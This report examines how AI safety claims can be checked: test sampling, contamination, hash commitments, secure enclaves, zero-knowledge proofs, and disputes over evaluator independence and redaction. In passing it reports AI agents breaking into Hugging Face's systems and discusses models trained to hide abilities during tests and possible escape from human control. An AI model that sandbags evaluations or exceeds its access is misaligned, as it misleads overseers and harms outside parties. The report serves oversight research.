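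The provider can avoid hand-picking by fixing the full list of items first and then drawing the examples once, at random. Drawing only once matters. If a chatbot fails 8% of the time and someone draws ten samples of 30, there is a 57% chance that at least one sample will contain no failures. Publishing only that sample would mislead readers even though each draw was random. The provider could use a number nobody controls, such as the next national lottery result, to determine the draw. It could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the list beforehand, so that readers could tell if anyone had swapped an item.

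Once the examples are public, developers can train on them, so the provider should replace them in the scored set. MLCommons wrote reserve prompts for AILuminate that it can rotate into the official set. Replacements from the same original pool should be about as difficult as the old items, so scores from different years will remain roughly comparable. ARC Prize Foundation instead releases a new version of its test about once a year. This protects better against leaks, but a score on ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether a system has improved since it took ARC-AGI-2.

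If the provider has to write new items later, it should run at least one older chatbot on both sets. Suppose a new chatbot fails 5% of the new items, and its predecessor failed 8% of the old ones. If the predecessor also fails 5% of the new items, the failure rate fell because the new items are easier.

Removing published items doesn't stop developers from training on imitations of them. MLCommons tries to prevent this with rules. For example, a developer can't tune its chatbot to refuse all questions about the topics in the test, and it can't advertise a grade for a version with different safeguards from the one MLCommons tested. Violations can lead to a permanent ban. Such rules may deter a company that wants the grade for its advertising, but they depend on MLCommons discovering violations.

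The provider can look for such training by comparing scores on the published and hidden items. ARC Prize Foundation's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives an early example. Icecuber, a program that won a 2020 competition, solved 39% of the public tasks but only 17% of the semi-private ones. A system by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. With 400 public tasks and 100 semi-private ones, chance can't plausibly explain a 22-point gap. The foundation now considers the semi-private tasks in that version of the benchmark harder, which could explain part of icecuber's gap, but Greenblatt's system scored no lower on them.

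Comparing the gaps of several systems is therefore more informative than looking at one. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well AI agents use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most models did better on the public tasks, which might just be slightly easier. But the average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. The paper treats this as a reason to investigate, not as evidence that OpenAI's models had memorised the tasks. That is reasonable, since models from one company may share strengths that happen to suit the public half.

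Small sets make these comparisons unreliable. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC AGI 2* describes the public evaluation tasks and both hidden sets as equally difficult for people, and the foundation's policy is to accept a gap of no more than three points. But if a system can solve 75% of all such tasks and each set is a random sample of 120, its scores on two sets will differ by more than three points about 60% of the time. Matching the tasks carefully would reduce this variation, but probably not enough to make three points a dependable limit. The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) scored 76.11% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, a gap just over the limit. The paper suggests that technical problems during the official run contributed to the gap, but chance alone could explain it.

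To compare a chatbot's failure rates on published and hidden safety test items, a provider would need hundreds of published items. If the chatbot failed 2% of 314 published items and 8% of 314 hidden ones, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance. With 30 items in each set, the same gap could easily be due to chance.

A small gap between a model's scores on the published and hidden tasks can mean that the hidden tasks have leaked, because a model that had learned both sets would do equally well on each. ARC Prize Foundation treats a shrinking gap as a possible warning of this. To rule it out, the provider would need some items that no company had ever received.

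### Examples from private conversations

The provider usually can't publish users' conversations, so it needs another source of examples to support claims about live use. It could ask clinicians to write synthetic conversations, or ask users for permission to publish real ones.

AILuminate uses only prompts that its suppliers created. Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible to use real people's prompts because of privacy and the nature of the requests. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 of the prompts for realism. But each test is one prompt and one reply, so AILuminate can't detect a chatbot that gradually encourages a delusion over several weeks. Synthetic conversations can be longer, but the people who write them may leave out the slang, spelling mistakes and sudden changes of subject that cause errors by a chatbot or its grader.

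Real conversations keep those details, but the people who agree to share them may not be typical. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and 10% of users with harmless conversations give permission, compared with 2% of users with harmful ones. About 0.02% of the shared conversations will then be harmful, a fifth of the true rate. If people were more willing to share conversations that had hurt them, the shared set would overstate the rate instead. Someone in a manic episode may also be unable to give meaningful consent, so the provider might have to wait until they recover to ask.

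Neither kind of substitute can establish a rate, but both can show readers what the metric counts. The provider can also measure how closely a substitute matches the real data. It could have clinicians write a synthetic version of each of 300 real conversations, run the company's grader on both versions, and publish the two error rates without releasing the originals. If the grader missed 10% of the harmful replies in the synthetic versions and 30% in the real ones, readers would know that the published examples overstated how well the grader detects harmful replies.

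## Can a result be checked while the test and the model both stay secret?

An assurance provider can hide its test items from the public, but it still has to send them to the company, because the model runs on the company's computers. Running the model on the provider's computers would avoid this, but few companies will hand over a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private.

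The developer wants to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its design, its training data and the details of its safeguards. The evaluator may need access to some of this, such as a version of the model without safeguards. It also has its own test items and methods to protect. The developer doesn't need to read the test items, but it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to watch everything the evaluator sends, including the test items.

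Bucknall and colleagues compare the evaluator's worry to the Volkswagen scandal. The company's cars used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise an official emissions test and change how their emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need such a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the computers that run the model. It could give the evaluator a safer version of the model than its customers use.

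### Contracts that forbid logging

Outside evaluators usually send their prompts through the developer's API, the connection that customers' software uses to reach the model. The developer may promise not to record the prompts. This arrangement works even with the largest models and needs no special hardware.

The evaluator can't easily tell whether the developer keeps its promise. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether developers apply their "zero data retention" policies to outside evaluations, and whether anyone could verify it if they did. An honest developer can also leak a test by accident, for example by copying the prompts into a training set along with ordinary traffic. A contract may entitle the evaluator to compensation for a leak, but the evaluator has to discover the leak to claim it. Evaluators also have little power to demand better terms, because developers take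 part voluntarily.

### Committing to a test with a hash

Readers can't see the hidden test, so they also don't know whether someone changed it after seeing the results. A hash commitment solves this problem with little computation.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. Someone who publishes the string therefore commits to the file without revealing it.

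Suppose a provider has 12,000 hidden prompts and wants to report how often a chatbot gives harmful replies to them. It could proceed as follows:

1. Commit: The provider attaches a long random number to each prompt, hashes each pair, and publishes the 12,000 strings. Without the random numbers, someone could guess a likely prompt, hash it and see whether it was on the list.
2. Test: The provider puts the prompts to the chatbot and grades the replies. It publishes the score, along with hashes of every reply and grade, prepared in the same way.
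3. Reveal a sample: A lottery result selects 300 prompts. The provider publishes these with their random numbers, replies and grades.
4. Check: Anyone can hash the 300 examples, compare the strings with the published ones, and read the replies to see whether they agree with the grades.

The provider can also hash the 12,000 strings in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one string is left. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, it only has to publish that final string at the start. It can later prove that a prompt was in the test by revealing the prompt, its random number and at most 14 other strings.

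If the provider had graded 120 harmful replies as harmless, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With only 12 such replies, the chance would be about 26%.

The commitment proves that the prompts, replies and grades haven't changed since the provider published the hashes, but not that the chatbot wrote the replies, because the provider could have invented them. The provider could also commit to ten different tests, run them all and report only the most flattering result, unless it has to list all its commitments in one public place. The company still receives every prompt during the test.

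A developer can make the same kind of commitment to its own private test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, suggest that a developer could show progress from one model to the next on a test it never publishes. Readers could tell from the hash that the test had stayed the same, but not whether the developer had trained the newer model on it.

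### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave can hide the test prompts from the developer and the model from the evaluator. It is a protected computing environment in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a hash of the software it is running. Outsiders can check this signed statement, called an attestation, and compare the hash with that of software they have inspected before they send in their private data.

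Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can share an enclave:

1. One of them rents the enclave from a cloud company. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Both request the attestation and check it.
3. The developer uploads the model's weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the prompts and the test code.
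4. Each reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret parts, provided that a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out of the enclave.
5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they have agreed on.

Trask and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. Their partner AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the replies, which its own staff then evaluated. In a second pilot, Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with private prompts about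 harmful content in a Singaporean context.

This was a large step up from a 2024 trial with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic that tested GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of a biology dataset. Trask and colleagues believe nobody had previously used an enclave to protect both one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed test.

They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip, and they did not measure it in the pilots. They say the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review. They did not publish the cost. They also did not publish Gemini's scores, so the pilots are evidence that the method works but not that the model is safe.

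The pilots also fell short of the full design. Gemini depends on proprietary Google code that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so the partners could not inspect or automatically check all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud company was also the developer that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. Using another company's cloud would separate these roles. Despite these gaps, AVERI had more protection than an ordinary API would have given it, since an ordinary API sends the developer every prompt in plain text.

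Larger models are harder to test this way. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, and current enclaves are generally unsuitable for running them. Two terabytes would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips. Enclaves also offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing AI chips in tamper-proof cases that erase their secret keys if someone tries to open them, but such devices still need considerable research.

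An attestation proves that particular software ran on a genuine chip. If the software also hashes the weights, readers can tell which model produced the result, but this doesn't show whether customers get the same model or whether the developer trained it to hide its abilities during tests. Petrie and colleagues think hardware might help rule out such training, but that doing so without exposing private information would be very difficult.

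### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. For an AI model, the developer rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of equations. The person checking the proof tests these equations at random points, which is much faster than repeating the calculation.

Checking a few random points is enough because different curves rarely meet. Two different straight lines, for instance, cross at most once. If a developer falsely claims that two lines are identical, checking one point chosen at random from a billion will miss the lie at most one time in a billion. Real proofs use more complicated curves and choose from far more points, and they mask the values so that the checker learns nothing about the model's weights.

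South and colleagues use this technique to prove a test score. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and, for each test item, generates a proof that a model with that hash produced the stated output. Readers can check the proofs and work out the score themselves, or the developer can add a proof of the score that keeps the individual outputs private.

Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days. Newer systems are much faster. The figures below for zkLLM, an earlier system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for Sable and FlashProve come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026).

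| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | Small language model, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 6.5 minutes for one run | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

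Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that price, proving a model's replies to 12,000 prompts would cost about $770 and take one GPU 13 days. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the model. About 19,000 proofs would expose the weights, and a single test of this size would produce more than half that number. Sable is therefore suitable mainly for models whose weights are already public.

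Anthropic developed FlashProve, which hides the weights of a much larger model. Solberg, whose company built Sable, notes that by default each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a passage of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process the same input.

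Both systems also prove results for a modified version of the model. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary slightly between runs, but these proofs require exact whole numbers. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 matches the original's most likely next token only 86.3% of the time, so their replies to the same prompt can soon diverge. A safety score proven for the whole-number version applies to users only if the company gives them that version.

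Song tries to avoid this problem by checking random samples of the ordinary model's calculations. At the default settings, however, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company secretly using a cheaper model, but a safety test has to catch a single altered sentence. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation, and the check could still miss a dangerous sentence in a long reply.

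A zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide the test from the developer, because the developer has to run the prompts through its model to generate the proof. Bucknall and colleagues make this criticism of earlier proposals, including South and colleagues', which assume the developer can see the whole audit.

The developer can keep the test secret, but South and colleagues warn that results on a private benchmark are "information-free in a vacuum". A company could prove that 99.9% of its chatbot's replies were safe on a test with a certain hash, even if all the prompts were harmless requests for recipes. The score would be more informative if readers could compare it with another model's score on the same test, or if a regulator they trusted had written the prompts. The company could also prove separate facts about the test, or let an outside body publish a random sample of it.

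### What a proven result leaves open

An assurance provider could combine these methods. It would publish a hash of the test, and the developer would publish a hash of the model's weights. An enclave would run the test and sign a result that includes both hashes. The provider would then publish a random sample of the prompts and replies. Readers would know that the model and test matching those hashes had produced the score, and the developer would see only the published prompts.

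Checking a result this way still wouldn't show whether the test measured the right thing. For example, AILuminate run inside an enclave would pass dangerous medical advice that came with the required warnings.

Readers also wouldn't know whether the company had released the tested model to the public. Showing this would require a separate attestation or proof for the replies users receive. South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge the company to prove that a particular reply came from the tested model. The company could reply immediately and generate a proof only when challenged. If it secretly used another model for 5% of replies, and users challenged 100 replies at random, they would catch it more than 99% of the time. The company would also have to commit to its hidden instructions and filters, because these can change a chatbot's behaviour even if the weights don't change.

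Participants at the AViD workshop thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running. Companies have their own reasons to want this proof, since it would help them detect tampering by an employee or intruder. Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype.

The main difficulty with claims about live use is labelling. A proof could confirm that OpenAI had correctly counted the flagged users in a particular set of logs. Like EY's audit of Meta, it wouldn't show that the labels were right. It also wouldn't show that the logs were complete.

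Researchers broadly agree that secure facilities for outside testing are possible, but developers and evaluators have set up few. They still have to decide what access each test needs, and engineers have to build systems that work with the largest models. Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware checks for their highest assurance level. But a hash commitment needs no special hardware or permission from the developer, so any evaluator could publish one before its next test.

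## What makes an assurance provider independent enough to believe?

Even with a hash commitment, readers have to trust the people who wrote the test, graded the replies and chose what to report. Those people usually depend on the company they are checking. The company picks them, decides what they may see and for how long, sometimes pays them, and can often stop them from publishing what they learned.

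### How a company can influence its evaluators

An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the companies it evaluates. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations, and it charges nothing for its evaluations. But Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Access is harder to replace than a fee, which another donor could cover, because only Anthropic can grant access to an unreleased version of Claude.

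Companies also control the timetable. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, says that evaluators often need at least 20 working days. OpenAI agreed to give the nonprofit SecureBio five working days to test GPT-6 Astra's biology skills before release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

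An evaluator may have other business with the company it evaluates. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company with access to its internal systems. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to persuade businesses to use Anthropic's AI. When NPR asked about this, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention the possible conflict.

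Even if every provider is honest, the company can gain an advantage by choosing among them. Suppose five providers could check a claim, and each has a 30% chance of missing a particular fault. A provider picked at random will miss it 30% of the time. But there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five would miss it, and a company that knows their methods well may be able to guess which one.

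### What happened when Gujarat changed who chose its auditors

The best experimental evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system on 473 plants.

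About half the plants, chosen at random, kept hiring and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent separate technicians to repeat a random share of the auditors' measurements (back-checks). In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Back-checks put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which made the plants appear compliant.

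By these figures, a clean report barely lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the limit. If all the violations that auditors reported were real, another 52% of all plants broke the limit but passed their audit. Since 93% of plants passed, about 56% of those with a clean report were in violation, compared with 59% of all plants.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system's main fault was its incentives rather than a shortage of honest or skilled auditors.

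The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Central payment alone might achieve much less than the full package did.

### How far the result applies to AI

AI evaluators face the same conflict of interest, because a provider that embarrasses a company may not be invited back. The experiment gives good reason to expect this to affect some reports, but it doesn't show that AI evaluators misreport as often as Gujarat's auditors did. METR and similar groups publish under their own names and care about their reputations with other researchers, while few people outside the regulator read a pollution audit.

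Back-checks would work well for a claim about how often a chatbot's replies are harmful. If one provider has doctors re-grade 10,500 replies, a second provider could have other doctors grade a random 2,100 of them again. The company would only have to keep the replies. Back-checks are much harder for a judgement such as "this model is unlikely to undermine its developer's control", because there is no single measurement to repeat.

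Two other differences make the AI problem harder. Gujarat had many auditing firms to assign, whereas only a few organisations can assess the most advanced models. The law also required the plants to submit an audit, so they couldn't turn away an auditor they disliked, while an AI company that takes part voluntarily can withdraw.

A central fund would also change little for METR, which doesn't take fees but does need access from companies. A reform for AI would therefore have to protect access as well as income.

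### FrontierMath and the undisclosed owner

A provider's ties to a company matter even when the provider only writes a test. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that it kept private to prevent contamination. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI revised its paper on the test to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

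OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this. After complaints in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming the funder until around o3's launch. He said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

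Epoch AI then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 50 problems in a harder set it released later in 2025. It also promised to tell contributors about funding and data access earlier in future projects.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, but that was a different version of the model, tested on a larger set of problems and probably with less computing power. Readers in December 2024 couldn't weigh the possibility that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because they believed that no AI company had seen the test. Secrecy protects a test from contamination only if the people with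 a reason to misuse it don't have it, so readers need to know who has a copy and who paid for the test, which Epoch AI could have told them without releasing any of the problems.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets.

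The report relied on two unnamed people who knew about the talks. They said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. The companies worried that an evaluator working in their offices could take secrets to a rival. One source said the companies had discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

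Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

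These replies do not contradict much of the story. Anthropic described its "current" talks, which is consistent with having asked for more a week earlier, and it confirmed that it wanted approval rights over new evaluators. Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they cause more trouble here because the information a company most wants to protect may also be the best evidence about a model's risks.

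Evaluators can prevent leaks without the developer controlling the report. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what METR's embedded team sees. Barring evaluators from working at two companies would shrink an already small pool and leave nobody able to compare how two companies handle the same risk.

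### What the evaluators asked for

The evaluators had set out their own terms on 18 September in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). By mid-October, more than 200 researchers had signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and don't make payment depend on the findings.
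2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. Companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
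5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, except for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

Many of the signatories work for organisations that would benefit from better access and funding. That is a reason to examine the conditions, but most are sound. The fourth addresses the weakness that METR disclosed about itself, and the first would probably disqualify Accenture as long as it helps sell Anthropic's products. The third has a large loophole, because a company can describe almost any useful evidence as intellectual property, and the letter doesn't name anyone to resolve disputes.

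### What the companies have agreed to since

Anthropic announced its terms for evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier need approval to publish. Those in the second can publish without it, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publishing rights and much more access.

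OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its contract in unusual detail, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the main terms of Apollo's.

| Agreement | Access | The company's power over the report | What the evaluator may tell readers about the limits |
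|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SecureBio (first tier) | One chapter of a risk report | Must approve publication | Not stated |
| Anthropic and METR (third tier) | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Can require redactions in narrow categories, but has no veto | That it considers a redaction unjustified, without revealing the content |
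| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months, with selected models and records and pre-approved staff | Can request redactions, including of evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions limit its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something staff said |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Can request redactions of non-public information, and bars results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

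METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the letter. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

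The rule on conversations with staff could matter more than the redactions. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents an evaluator from reporting rumors as fact, but an employee who knows about a hidden problem will often be the only source for it. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three people who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated a serious incident at the company. According to thezvi, OpenAI said they had improperly shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right, the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to speak to an evaluator.

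The ban on publishing results about internal-only models also keeps from the public the findings that outsiders are least able to get elsewhere. But OpenAI sends Transluce's unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above management will see those findings.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the members of some research teams and gives each evaluator different terms. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But Transluce confirms the point about approval, saying that OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds as long as OpenAI doesn't stretch them to exclude its critics.

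Goodfire's role is hardly assurance. Its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

### How redaction works in practice

Two METR reports show what happens after a company reads the draft. The first covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated it at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

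METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. They also admitted, Reuters reports, that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

The researchers deserve credit for the admission, but it makes their report harder to interpret. Unlike a visible redaction, a sentence they decided not to write leaves nothing for readers to allow for. "Tone" and "emphasis" also matter because most people will know the report only from its summary. OpenAI didn't need a veto to have this influence, because the researchers wanted it and other companies to keep inviting evaluators.

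The same concern appears in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several developers. METR tried to avoid inviting striking comparisons between the companies, although a ranking is among the things the public would most like to see. METR stood by this report's conclusions too, and asked for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

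Anthropic redacted much more in the second case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

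Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision to redact in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

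His second reason deserves more weight than the first, since a faster race could harm people outside Anthropic. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions safety alone would have justified. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had been made, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table is far more useful than publishing nothing, but it doesn't let readers reach an independent view. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about some of them.

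In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks outside checks are valuable but doubts that the field is ready to rely on them, because companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could clearly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. More experts need to see the evidence if they can't yet agree on what it means. This argument is weaker for a figure such as "0.10% of replies were harmful", where the provider can follow an agreed method and has few trade secrets to protect.

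Even so, METR's access gave the public information it wouldn't otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

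A company's formal rights therefore don't reliably predict what it will do. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a third METR review in October or redacted any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of the review's conclusions changed. But that review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it had less to reveal. The public saw less of the evidence where METR had much better access and Anthropic had no veto over its conclusions.

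### Do evaluations give companies credibility they haven't earned?

Some campaigners against extinction risk from AI think that outside evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that an evaluation protects people only if someone must act on a bad result, and they know of no model that a company had to withhold because of one. They also object that evaluations reverse the burden of proof, because the company carries on until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous, when the company ought to show that the model is safe. Finally, they say that evaluators depend on the companies for access and often employ former company staff, so the public may mistake the evaluators' politeness for reassurance.

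Evaluators concede part of this. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, once said in an interview that METR's work up to then hadn't provided meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal authority to raise the alarm. UK AISI says its evaluations are not meant to certify any system as safe. The signatories of the evaluators' letter describe embedded evaluations as an addition to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not a replacement for them.

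Their defenders also argue that a law requiring outside checks would be useless if nobody knew how to carry them out. Evaluators are developing the methods and staff that a regulator would need, and lawmakers have drawn on their findings. Staff do move between evaluators and companies, but financial regulators have the same problem, because people who understand a specialised industry have usually worked in it.

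Critics are right that an evaluation can't stop a release by itself. Their claim that evaluators merely improve companies' reputations fits some cases more than others. A company gains unearned credit when it announces that a respected organisation has "assessed" its model but readers never learn what the assessment covered. METR's November review brought little credit to the company it assessed, because it cast doubt on that company's account of its own warning threshold. The difference depends mainly on whether the evaluator can publish an unwelcome conclusion in its own words, so readers should give no credit for an evaluation until its conclusion is public.

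### Which remedies would help most

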